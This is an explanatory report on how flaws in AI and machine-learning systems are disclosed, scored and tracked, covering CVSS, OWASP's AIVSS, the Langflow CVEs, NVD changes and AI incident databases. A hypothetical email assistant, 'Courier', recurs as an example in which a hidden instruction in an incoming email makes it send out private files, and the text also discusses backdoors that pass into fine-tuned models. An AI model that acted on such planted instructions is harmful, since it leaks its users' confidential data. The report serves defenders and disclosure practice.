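A researcher who reports a flaw may wait a long time for an answer. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 65% of the policies that mention AI promised a response within a stated time, compared with 31% of the others. They were also more likely to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test products in good faith (67% compared with 18%). This is probably because companies with mature security teams tend both to write fuller policies and to mention AI in them.

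Flaw reports are harder to triage for a model than for a software library because everyone expects models to make mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. If the filter misses one email, the developer can at most add that email to the training data, but a simple method for getting any email past the filter deserves a formal report. Other mistakes are unacceptable even once. The recipient of a report therefore has to know what the model was supposed to do before deciding whether it has a flaw.

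Under a proposed procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure, the developer first publishes an extended model card, which sets out the model's purpose and the limits of its intended use. Any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope counts as a flaw. Finders submit their evidence through a partly automated system that tries to reproduce the behaviour, and an independent panel settles disputes. The procedure covers much more than vulnerability disclosure does, because flaws in this sense include bias and other failures that involve no attacker.

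A developer could write the model card so narrowly that hardly anything counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues partly guard against this by letting the scope expand to include common uses that the developer did not foresee. The panel could also overrule a developer that rejects valid reports by claiming its error rate is normal, but it would have authority only over developers that agreed to take part. Organisers tried the procedure at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention held in 2024, where participants received model cards and submitted statistical evidence, and a panel ruled on disputes. Longpre and colleagues count this as a demonstration that the approach is feasible, but everyone at the convention had accepted the rules, which made it an easier test than a dispute over a product that a company is selling.

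### The embargo and the fix

Once the foundation has confirmed the fault in Larder, it has to decide whom to tell before it tells the public. Suppliers that include Larder in their own products need time to update them, but each company it tells makes a leak more likely.

OpenAI published a plan for this problem in October 2026, after spending two months on a response to critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The plan is for ordinary software, but a widely used machine-learning library would raise the same difficulties. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

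1. The maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice, such as distributors that have to adapt the fix to older versions.
3. Government agencies join the response.
4. The maintainers inform a wider group of distributors, service providers and operators.
5. The patch comes out, and the participants publish guidance and help people install it.

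The maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, based on how many people each one protects or how it protects them, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only the information it needs for its work. The group reconsiders the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if details leak, if the repair stalls in a way that endangers users, or if a public patch reveals the flaw. Open-source libraries like Larder are particularly exposed to this last risk, because as soon as a maintainer posts a code change that stops the loader from running hidden code, anyone following the project can guess what was wrong with the previous version.

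When a model runs only on its supplier's machines, a repair can reach every customer within minutes, so long advance notice is less necessary. However, if a finder's attack on Courier stops working, she may not know whether the supplier fixed the leak or switched to another version of the model for unrelated reasons. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of hosted models often cannot see version numbers, so she should ask the supplier to confirm what it changed and when. Integrators need the same information, because if one has arranged to keep using an older version of the model, a repair to the newest version may not protect its customers.

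### Publishing early or waiting for a fix

The main argument for delaying publication is that attackers read advisories too. If the researcher published the fault in Larder on the day she found it, attackers could start making malicious model files before the maintainers had begun the repair. A rushed fix may also fail. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process that people run and that rests on trust, however quickly AI finds vulnerabilities and creates exploits.

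However, the case for waiting depends on nobody else knowing about the flaw. The security company Calif found one of the PHP flaws with help from an OpenAI model, and Wiz, another security company, independently found and reported both. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaw, attackers can too, and cheaper AI tools make this more likely. A known publication date also puts pressure on suppliers. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument and will shorten its deadline for serious bugs to 30 days in January 2027.

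Publishing early helps most when users can protect themselves without a fix. The medical laboratory that uses Larder, for example, could stop opening files from strangers the same afternoon. If attackers are already spreading malicious files, secrecy mainly keeps the laboratory from taking that precaution, so the foundation should publish a warning even if version 2.2 is weeks away.

Waiting for a fix before disclosing is hard to justify when no complete fix exists. Nobody knows how to make a language model immune to hidden instructions, so an embargo that lasted until then would leave Courier's customers uninformed indefinitely. It makes more sense to tie the embargo to a mitigation. The finder could give Courier's supplier a few weeks to make the assistant ask for consent before it sends a file, after which both would publish. An early case also ended in a mitigation. Researchers had shown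 that they could copy the learned email filter of the security company Proofpoint by using the scores it gave to messages. The remedy was to limit the information that the filter returned, which removed the easiest way to copy the model, although copying it was still possible in principle.

It is less clear how much detail to publish about a flaw that can be mitigated but not fixed. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that disclosures about machine learning should try harder to include exploits. Academic researchers often ignore practical obstacles to their attacks, such as gaining access to the system or coping with changes in light, so readers cannot tell whether the attacks would work outside a laboratory. A working exploit would show this, but for Courier it would also be an email that anyone could copy and send. The researcher could give the exact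 wording to the suppliers and the coordinator, and publish only the conditions under which the attack works, the number of trials and the success rate. Readers could then judge the danger, though they would have to trust her figures.

### What a usable advisory contains

To act on an advisory, readers need to know which versions and settings are affected, what an attacker can achieve, how to fix or mitigate the flaw, and how to check for earlier attacks. The advisory should also state whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw.

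| | Larder | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | Versions up to 2.1, with default settings | The hosted service between two stated dates |
| Possible attack | A model file runs hidden code when somebody opens it | An incoming email makes the assistant send out private files |
| Repair | Version 2.2 blocks the code | The assistant now asks for consent before sending a file |
| What users should do | Install 2.2 and re-examine model files they opened earlier | Search their logs for files sent to unknown addresses |
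| Remaining risk | Copies of Larder inside other products | The model may still follow hidden instructions in other ways |

Courier's advisory should also report how many times the supplier repeated the attack after the change, and with what result.

The advisory should name the finder if she wants credit. Credit matters most where there is no bounty, since it may be the only reward for weeks of work. If two people reported the flaw independently, as happened with PHP, the supplier should credit both. Piao and colleagues also found two companies whose policies address researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose that AI helped produce a report.

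Guidance that CPO Magazine summarises recommends publishing advisories where people can read them without a login or subscription, and considering direct notices to customers. It also recommends the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard for machine-readable advisories with fixed fields. A hospital that runs thousands of programs can then use software to collect its suppliers' advisories every day and pick out the relevant ones. The CERT/CC's vulnerability notes already comply with CSAF.

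### Finding the affected library or model

The hospital may never have installed Larder and still have three copies, each inside another company's product. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so if the hospital has one for its photo app, it can check whether the app contains Larder 2.1. This works best when the list and the advisory use the same name, but names are unreliable. Python programmers, for instance, install PyTorch under the name "torch". A package URL avoids the confusion by putting the source, name and version into one short identifier. For Larder 2.1 it would be `pkg:pypi/larder@2.1`, where "pypi" stands for the public index of Python packages.

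A match shows that the app contains the faulty code, but the app may never use that code on a file from outside. Its supplier can explain this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which lists a product's status for a given vulnerability as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. If the photo app opens only the model that came with it, a "not affected" statement spares the hospital an urgent update. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI's VEX output with the statuses exploited, investigating and remediated. These do not match the usual four, and a product can be affected without having been exploited, so recipients may have to translate them.

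Models are harder to track than libraries. Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that machine learning had no common naming scheme for products like the NVD's for software. Package URLs can now identify a particular revision of a model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and some bill-of-materials formats have entries for models and datasets. These tools are enough to find an exact copy of a poisoned model. But people often fine-tune a public model and upload the result under a new name. The new weights can keep the backdoor without matching the old identifier or the old file's digital fingerprint. The hospital could find such a copy only if its maker had recorded the original model.

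Customers of a hosted model have no file to search for. The hospital's bill of materials might list Courier as a service, but it could not show which model was answering on a given day. To find out whether the assistant was vulnerable when a doctor used it in April, the hospital would have to compare its logs with the dates in the supplier's advisory.

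## How severity and urgency are judged

A hospital that finds Larder 2.1 in three of its products still has to decide which copy to deal with first, and whether any is more urgent than the other repairs due that week. It needs to know how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an attack is, and what to do in its own circumstances. Security teams have different tools for these questions.

| Question | Tool | Result |
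|---|---|---|
| How bad would exploitation be? | Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A score from 0 to 10 |
| How likely is it? | Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The estimated probability of attacks in the next 30 days |
| Has it already happened? | Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue | Listed or not listed |
| What should this organisation do? | Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | A decision, such as acting at once or waiting for a routine update |

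The CVSS score covers only the first of these four questions, though people often use it to answer them all. A CVE ID alone answers none of them. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at the July 2026 forum, in notes published by the CVE Program, that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should address it first.

### Working out a CVSS score

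FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, owns CVSS. Many published scores still use version 3.1. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* describes the base score as a measure of severity that stays constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across the environments where the product is used. Two other groups of metrics adjust the base score, one for facts that change over time, such as whether an exploit is available, and the other for a particular organisation's circumstances.

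Suppose a model server has a flaw that lets anyone who can reach it over the network take full control without logging in. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the base score as follows when the harm stays within the vulnerable component's own security boundary:

$$\text{Base score} = \text{Roundup}(\min(\text{Impact} + \text{Exploitability},\ 10))$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

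$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

*C*, *I* and *A* are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each counts as 0.56 if it is high. When all three are high, the bracket comes to 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915, and the impact to 5.87. The other four terms describe where the attack comes from (attack vector), how difficult it is (attack complexity), what access the attacker must already have (privileges required) and whether a victim must do something (user interaction). The second column of figures shows what changes if a victim must first load a malicious model.

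| Term | Open model server | Victim must load a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity: low | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: none | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| User interaction | 0.85 (none) | 0.62 (required) |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Base score, rounded up | 9.8 | 8.8 |

Scores from 9.0 count as critical and those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, so one answer about the victim's behaviour moves the flaw into a lower band. Other answers are open to argument. An assessor might call the attack vector local because the harmful model is a file on the victim's own disk, which lowers the vector's weight to 0.55 and the score to 7.8. Records of very similar faults in unsafe loaders can therefore have different scores.

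Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) was released on 1 November 2023. NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* news page lists its changes as finer base metrics, a new supplemental group and a different method of determining severity. Experts ranked groups of similar vulnerabilities, and the calculator now looks up the score for a vulnerability's group and adjusts it within that group, instead of adding two sub-scores. A new metric called attack requirements covers conditions in the target that the attacker depends on. Assessors also rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems.

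FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 combines the base metrics with defaults that assume the highest severity for threats and for the user's environment. The score reflects a worst case until an organisation replaces these defaults with its own information. The supplemental metrics, which include safety and whether attackers can automate the attack, do not affect the score.

### Where the formula fits machine learning badly

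CVSS works as well for a model server with a missing login check as for any other server. It is harder to apply to Courier, the invented email assistant that sends out private files when it reads a hidden instruction. Courier scores 6.5 under version 3.1 if the attacker needs no account, the user has to ask for a summary, and the attack affects only confidentiality.

The CVSS score is 6.5 whether the attack works in 28% of attempts or in 1%. An assessor could lower it to 5.3 by rating the attack complexity as high because the attack often fails, but attack complexity has only two possible values, as does the attack requirements metric in version 4.0. A success rate would also fit poorly in a base score, which is supposed to stay constant, because the rate can change whenever the supplier changes the model.

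The damage also depends on Courier's permissions. One company may let it read a single folder, while another gives it every contract and payroll file. The base score has to assume a reasonable worst case for both. Only the company itself can adjust the environmental metrics to fit its own setup, and it needs to know what Courier can read to do so.

Poisoned outputs are hard to score in CVSS because it rates integrity impact only as none, low or high. Suppose an attacker on the network can tamper with a hospital's image classifier so that it misses tumours in pictures with a certain mark. An assessor who sees a limited change to a few outputs would rate the impact low, which gives a score of 5.3. An assessor who considers a missed tumour a serious loss of integrity would rate it high, which gives 7.5. The formula doesn't account for how many decisions depend on the model or whether a doctor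 checks them.

A backdoor may also pass from a poisoned model to models that others later fine-tune from it. CVSS version 4.0 can record harm to connected systems, but an assessor cannot rate harm to models that don't exist yet. The likely number of these fine-tuned models may matter more than anything in the score, and it belongs in the advisory's text.

### OWASP's scoring proposal for agents

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, writes that scoring agents and language models is one of the hardest problems in vulnerability management and that methods based on CVE records were not built for it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026.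 The version on OWASP's project site is 0.8.

The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

$$\text{Uplift} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{\text{Factor sum}}{10} \times \text{Threat multiplier}$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{Uplift}) \times \text{Mitigation factor}$$

The factor sum covers ten characteristics of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

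- acting without human approval
- control of outside tools
- reliance on natural language
- use of context
- variable behaviour
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

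If Courier's leak has a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.0, a factor sum of 4.5 and a demonstrated exploit, the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 1.75, which raises the score to 7.7 (high). If the supplier then adds a partly effective consent check, the score falls to 6.4 (medium).

The proposal highlights factors that CVSS misses. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, independence or memory. This is sound advice for prompt injection because nobody can patch it completely.

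The main objection is that the formula adds much unvalidated judgement to a score that already depends on judgement. All ten factors have equal weight, so long-term memory counts as much as acting in critical systems without approval. OWASP gives no evidence from incidents for these weights. It says the mitigation floor of 0.67 is a "provisional anchor" that its designers agreed on and still needs calibration with real deployments.

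OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but the mitigation factor can push the final score well below that. With strong mitigation the highest possible score is 6.7, so even a flaw that attackers are exploiting could never rank above medium. The agent's tool access counts twice, because assessors are supposed to consider it when they rate harm to other systems in CVSS 4.0 and then score it again separately. The score still doesn't include how often an attack succeeds, and highly variable behaviour raises it even when that variability makes a particular attack less reliable.

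OWASP itself warns against averaging the scores or using decimals to rank flaws within the same band. Its project team is working on a version of SSVC for agents, meant to help organisations turn the scores into decisions. For now, the ten factors are a useful checklist for a company deciding what an agent may do, but there is little reason to base repair deadlines on the total.

### Two flaws in Langflow

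Langflow is an open-source tool that lets people build agents by connecting components on a screen. CVE-2025-3248 described a function that ran code for visitors who had not logged in, and the maintainers fixed it by requiring a login. In March 2026, a second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was found in a different function. According to the record republished by GCVE (2026), this function builds public workflows, so it has to work without a login. It also accepted a visitor's own workflow, including Python code, and ran that code without isolating it. Requiring a login would not have suited this function, so the maintainers had to change what it accepted.

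Both flaws have a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8. The NVD gives the second an exploitability value of 3.9 and an impact value of 5.9, the same as for the open model server above. GitHub, the CNA, scored the second flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. The two versions use different formulas, so the different scores do not show a disagreement about the flaw.

The dates are more informative.

| Date in 2026 | CVE-2026-33017 |
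|---|---|
| 17 March | GitHub reserves the CVE ID |
| 18 March | Decoy servers record the first known attack attempts |
| 20 March | GitHub publishes the CVE record |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies to apply the fix |

The decoys belonged to the security company Sysdig. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the attempts came within 20 hours of disclosure. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) quotes Sysdig as saying that attackers often turn such flaws into working attacks before anyone publishes exploit code. The attempts against decoys show that attackers were looking for vulnerable servers, but not how many real ones they entered.

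GitHub published the record about 60 hours after reserving the ID, which was well within the CVE Program's limits for disclosed vulnerabilities but too late to serve as a first warning. The KEV listing came a week after the first exploitation attempts, so an administrator who waited for it would have left the server exposed for that week. CISA took longer to list the older flaw, CVE-2025-3248, adding it to the catalogue in May 2025, about four weeks after the CVE record appeared. That delay may differ from the time attackers needed to exploit the flaw. According to The Hacker News, attackers were still targeting it in March 2026.

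A flaw's absence from the KEV catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it, partly because the catalogue lists only vulnerabilities with CVE IDs. This excludes flaws such as ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's research agent. A listing is strong evidence of exploitation and should outweigh small differences in CVSS scores.

EPSS is meant to help before such evidence exists. It uses a statistical model to estimate how likely attacks are across the internet, but doesn't account for whether a particular company has exposed its server. On 11 November 2026, it gave the second Langflow flaw a probability of 96%, higher than for 99.8% of scored vulnerabilities. The attacks had been public knowledge for nearly eight months by then, so this score doesn't show whether EPSS would have warned anyone in time.

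The Langflow record also has conflicting data on which versions are affected, which severity scores don't show. GitHub's entry lists every version before 1.9.0, while the NVD's product data lists only versions before 1.8.2. A scanner that uses NVD data would not flag a server running 1.8.2, but one that uses GitHub's data would. Until the maintainers resolve the difference, the cautious choice is to install 1.9.0 or later.

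### Turning the evidence into a decision

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed SSVC, which replaces the single score with a decision tree. CISA publishes answers to three of the tree's questions for many CVE records. For the second Langflow flaw, it recorded that attackers were exploiting the flaw, that they could automate the attack and that a successful attack would give them total control of the software. An organisation then adds what CISA cannot know, such as how much the organisation's essential work or public safety depends on the system. The possible decisions in CISA's version range from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately.

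Two organisations can follow the same decision tree and correctly reach different decisions. For example, a bank running Langflow on a public server needs to fix a vulnerability urgently, while a student running it on a disconnected laptop can wait.

CISA (2026) applied similar reasoning to US federal agencies in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June. It replaced two earlier directives, including the one that had set deadlines for vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue. Tenable lists four factors that now determine the deadline, none of which is the CVSS score: whether the system is exposed, whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate it, and how much control they would gain.

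The resulting matrix has 16 tiers. In the most dangerous cases, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and look for signs of an intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They can leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade. Langflow's two-week deadline in April came from the old rules, and a publicly exposed server with the same flaw would now probably fall into the three-day group.

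Inside Privacy notes that an agency may get a later deadline if it takes a system off the internet, and that the accompanying guidance recommends identifying the most urgent cases within two hours of a KEV listing. The guidance does not address vulnerabilities without a patch, so it offers little help with a language model that follows hidden instructions. The agency would have to restrict the model's permissions or stop using it.

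### More vulnerabilities, fewer independent scores

Suppliers and researchers are publishing vulnerabilities faster than NIST's analysts can assess them. By 18 September 2026 the year's total had passed 67,000 CVE records, and SC Media (2026) cites a projection of about 96,000 by the end of December. These records cover all kinds of software, and only a small part of them concern machine learning. At the CVE Program's forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security warned against treating this growth as a catastrophe, since CVE is a naming system and only a small fraction of the named vulnerabilities need urgent action. That fraction is hard to identify when the records are incomplete.

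NIST tried to analyse every record in the NVD until 15 April 2026. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

NIST now prioritises certain classes of vulnerability, including those in the KEV catalogue and those in software it defines as critical. It still lists other records but does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. It also moved backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into the unscheduled group, and it re-examines a changed record only if the change materially affects its analysis. Anyone can email a request for an exception, but NIST promises to act only as resources allow.

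NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score if the CNA has supplied one. For a flaw like Langflow's, readers might now see only GitHub's 9.3, without the NVD's 9.8. Losing the second score matters little when both lead to the same action, but CNAs are often the product's suppliers, who have some reason to prefer a low score, and a CNA that found the flaw may prefer a high one. A small machine-learning library is less likely to be in a priority class, so its users may have only the CNA's score, or none.

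The NVD added CISA's SSVC answers and the CNAs' own data on affected products on 17 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026). GCVE's copy of the Langflow record contains both. The SSVC answers are arguably more useful than another base score for deciding what to do first.

In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with comments due by 13 October. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists seven subjects for comment, including risk assessment and the format of vulnerability data. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), respondents could also address whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are adequate as AI changes the field.

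NIST is building its own AI tool to help enrich records and presented early results at a webinar on 17 September. The tool could shorten the backlog, but it would not by itself catch invented flaws like those reported in SQLite.

CISA is focusing on the quality of CVE records before they reach the NVD. On 22 September it published a framework for moving the CVE Program from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". The framework covers governance, participation, technical infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures for record content are the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often CNAs correct records after publication.

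The second measure could mislead, because frequent corrections may mean either that the first versions were poor or that the CNA maintains its records well. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that the framework sets no targets or deadlines for the measures. The framework will therefore change little for users in the near future, so they need a way to decide with the data they have.

### An order for making decisions

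In ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 advises businesses to look at evidence of real attacks and at their own exposure before a CVSS score, and to use several sources instead of a single database. Combined with the questions in SSVC and CISA's directive, this suggests the following order for a machine-learning system:

1. **Check whether the flaw is present.** Look for the product and version, including copies inside other products, and read the supplier's statement about whether its product uses the faulty code. If the databases disagree about the fixed version, assume the later one.
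2. **Check whether an attacker can reach it.** For a server, this means access from the internet or from a network that strangers can enter. For a loader or an assistant, it means files, emails or web pages that outsiders can supply.
3. **Look for attacks.** Consult the KEV catalogue, the supplier's advisory and reports from security companies. Use EPSS when there is no direct evidence, and do not treat a missing listing as reassurance.
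4. **Work out what the attacker would gain here.** The CVSS metrics are a good starting point. Add the passwords on the machine, the agent's permissions, the decisions that depend on the model and any models trained from it.
5. **Choose an action and a deadline.** Install the fix, restrict access, withdraw permissions or take the system offline. If attackers may have arrived first, look for signs of an intrusion as well.

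This order applies when a fix takes a lot of work or there are many fixes to make. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable than fixing it. If an update to Larder takes ten minutes and the hospital can test it safely, the hospital should install it and skip the analysis.

Following the order leads to different advice for the two organisations that run Larder 2.1 directly, even though the score is 8.8 for both. The medical laboratory opens models from strangers, so it should stop doing that the same day, install version 2.2 and check the models it has already loaded. The bank opens only its own models, so it can include version 2.2 in its next regular update, provided that strangers cannot write to the folder where it keeps them.

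Courier's customers have no version to install. If the assistant can read confidential files and send messages to anyone, a company should remove one of those permissions until the supplier has tested a mitigation, even if the leak has no CVE ID or severity score.

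## Where flaws and incidents without a CVE ID are recorded

Many flaws and attacks that matter to users of machine learning never get a CVE ID. The leak in Courier may lack one because nobody requested one, and a deliberately malicious model may not be eligible. Other databases cover some of these cases. A few record harms that AI systems have caused, mostly from press reports, while others list faulty or malicious software packages.

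### Databases of AI harms and attacks

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and classes potential harms separately as issues. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and Piao and colleagues report that each incident gets a manual review and labels from several classification schemes. An incident remains an allegation after this review, because a reviewer who reads news reports cannot examine a company's log files to find out what happened.

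AIID mostly covers events without an attacker. Its optional labels include the attacker's intent, but contributors use them unevenly and most entries have only the basic fields, so a search by intent will miss some deliberate attacks.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, uses "vulnerability" more broadly than the CVE Program does, to include ethical and performance problems. One of its 2025 reports describes bias in a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model's rating of a neutral sentence about where a film was made changed depending on the country named. This bias is a flaw, but it would not help anyone break into a system. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. With so few entries, a product's absence from AVID is weak evidence that it has no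 flaws.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies describe attacks step by step, so they are more useful to a defender than a list of harms, although some describe researchers' exercises rather than real intrusions. MITRE also runs an incident-sharing scheme, which Bieringer and colleagues call the only approach that focuses on AI security reporting. According to a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the scheme passes reports to other organisations but offers no route to public disclosure, so outsiders cannot use it to look up an incident.

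The largest collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news and research papers. The OECD's common format for describing incidents has 29 fields, including who was harmed and how. Bieringer and colleagues point out that none of the fields covers the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. A hospital could learn from such an entry that another hospital's patients were harmed, but not which weakness to fix in its own systems.

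### Databases of software packages

GitHub's advisories, such as the one for PyTorch's loading flaw, have identifiers that begin with "GHSA" and can be published without a CVE ID. OSV combines advisories from GitHub and other sources in one machine-readable format, so a scanner can check a project's packages against all of them.

OSV also has identifiers for malicious packages, which cannot get CVE IDs. These identifiers begin with "MAL" and come from a list kept by the Open Source Security Foundation. For example, *MAL-2025-3484* covers a Python package called yolov8mini, whose name resembles that of a popular family of image-recognition models. The entry lists the package's versions and includes a digital fingerprint.

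ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) in May 2025, contrary to Krawczyk and colleagues' statement that the agency does not maintain a vulnerability repository. The EUVD has its own identifiers but mostly combines information from elsewhere, including CVE records, so it is more useful as a second source on known vulnerabilities than as a place to record flaws that the CVE Program excludes.

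Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections as they stood on 25 June 2025. The formats, CVE links and reproducibility judgements for the first four databases in this table are from their comparison.

| Database | What an entry describes | Main sources | Checks | Format | Links to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near-harm | Press and papers, often through public submissions | Manual review; cases not reproducible | CSV | No |
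| AVID | A vulnerability in the broad sense, or a report of one | Press, papers and contributors | Cases not reproducible | JSON | Through the NVD |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack or exercise | Press and papers | Cases not reproducible | JSON | Yes |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard | Press and papers | Cases not reproducible | CSV | No |
| GitHub advisories | A flawed or malicious package | Maintainers, finders and other databases | GitHub reviews some entries | JSON | If an ID exists |
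| OSV | A flawed or malicious package | Other databases | Depends on the source | JSON | If an ID exists |
| EUVD | A vulnerability in a product | CVE records, suppliers and national response teams | Depends on the source | JSON | If an ID exists |

Bieringer and colleagues found reproducible cases in only three of the nine collections: the AI Risk Database, the bug bounty platform huntr and LVE, an academic collection of flaws in language models. These are also the only three they list as taking direct submissions. This makes sense, since the person who finds a flaw can supply the steps that trigger it, which a journalist usually can't do.

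### The Ultralytics compromise

Ultralytics makes a Python package for running YOLO models, which detect objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker put malicious code into four versions of the package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first compromised the project's GitHub Actions workflows, which automatically build and publish new versions, and then its PyPI token, a key for uploading packages. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in PyPI.

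According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 was available from 20:51 UTC on 4 December until 09:15 the next morning. Version 8.3.42, which also contained the malicious code, came out three and a half hours later and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, and 8.3.45 was available for about eight hours.

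The CVE rules allow an ID for a tampered product, but Snyk's database entry, *Malicious Embedded Code Affecting ultralytics package* (2024), lists the CVE ID as "not available". Other entries for the same event, each with a different identifier, include Safety's *PyPi* (2024), OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) and Mend.io's *WS-2024-0006* (2026).

| Identifier | Database | Date of entry | Information |
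|---|---|---|---|
| SNYK-PYTHON-ULTRALYTICS-8492063 | Snyk | 8 December 2024 | Affected versions; weakness type CWE-506, embedded malicious code |
| PVE-2024-74473 | Safety | 9 December 2024 | Affected versions and advisory, for account holders only |
| PYSEC-2024-154 | OSV | 10 December 2024 | What the code did and when it ran |
| WS-2024-0006 | Mend.io | 15 May 2026 | Affected versions, name of the mining program and method of attack |

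All four entries are dated after the attacker's last uploads, so they mainly help people find copies they have already installed. A company with two scanners might get two alerts with different identifiers and think it has two problems. GCVE's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) avoids this by keeping the original identifier. OSV also lists a GitHub advisory, GHSA-7x29-qqmq-v6qc, as "related", which in OSV's format means a connected problem rather than another name for the same one. The advisory probably covers the flaw in the build process that let the attacker in.

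According to OSV, the malicious code downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software when a user created a YOLO model. The code was in the files on PyPI but not in the public GitHub repository, so reading the source there would not have revealed it.

The accounts differ on how the attacker published the last two versions. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, attribute all four to the compromised workflow. Snyk reports that the attacker uploaded the last two directly to PyPI, which fits PyPI's statement about the token. If Snyk is right, a project that repairs its workflow after such an attack but doesn't replace its upload token remains vulnerable to another attack.

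These entries do not show how many machines ran the miner. Schulz and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, wrote only that the number of victims was potentially "substantial". Download figures would not give the number either, because one download can supply many machines and some copies never run. A hospital could use the version numbers to search its own computers, but would then have to work out whether anyone had created a YOLO model while a bad version was installed. OSV's description mentions only mining, but the attacker may also have done something else on some of the machines.

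### Why incident counts mislead

Press-based collections miss quiet intrusions. If a thief copies a laboratory's model weights, the public sees no harm, and the laboratory may not notice or may prefer to say nothing. A chatbot that insults its users is much more likely to reach the news. Piao and colleagues linked 320 AIID incidents to AI companies and compared them with the companies' disclosure policies and with academic research. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the companies and academics concentrated on technical flaws. Attacks are therefore scarce in AIID partly because journalists cannot see many of them.

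Collections that rely on voluntary reports have a different bias. A company that investigates its incidents and publishes the results will supply more entries than a competitor that does neither, so it may look less secure. Anonymous reports could reduce this bias, but Bieringer and colleagues found them in only one of the nine collections, a set of 32 incidents that academic researchers gathered.

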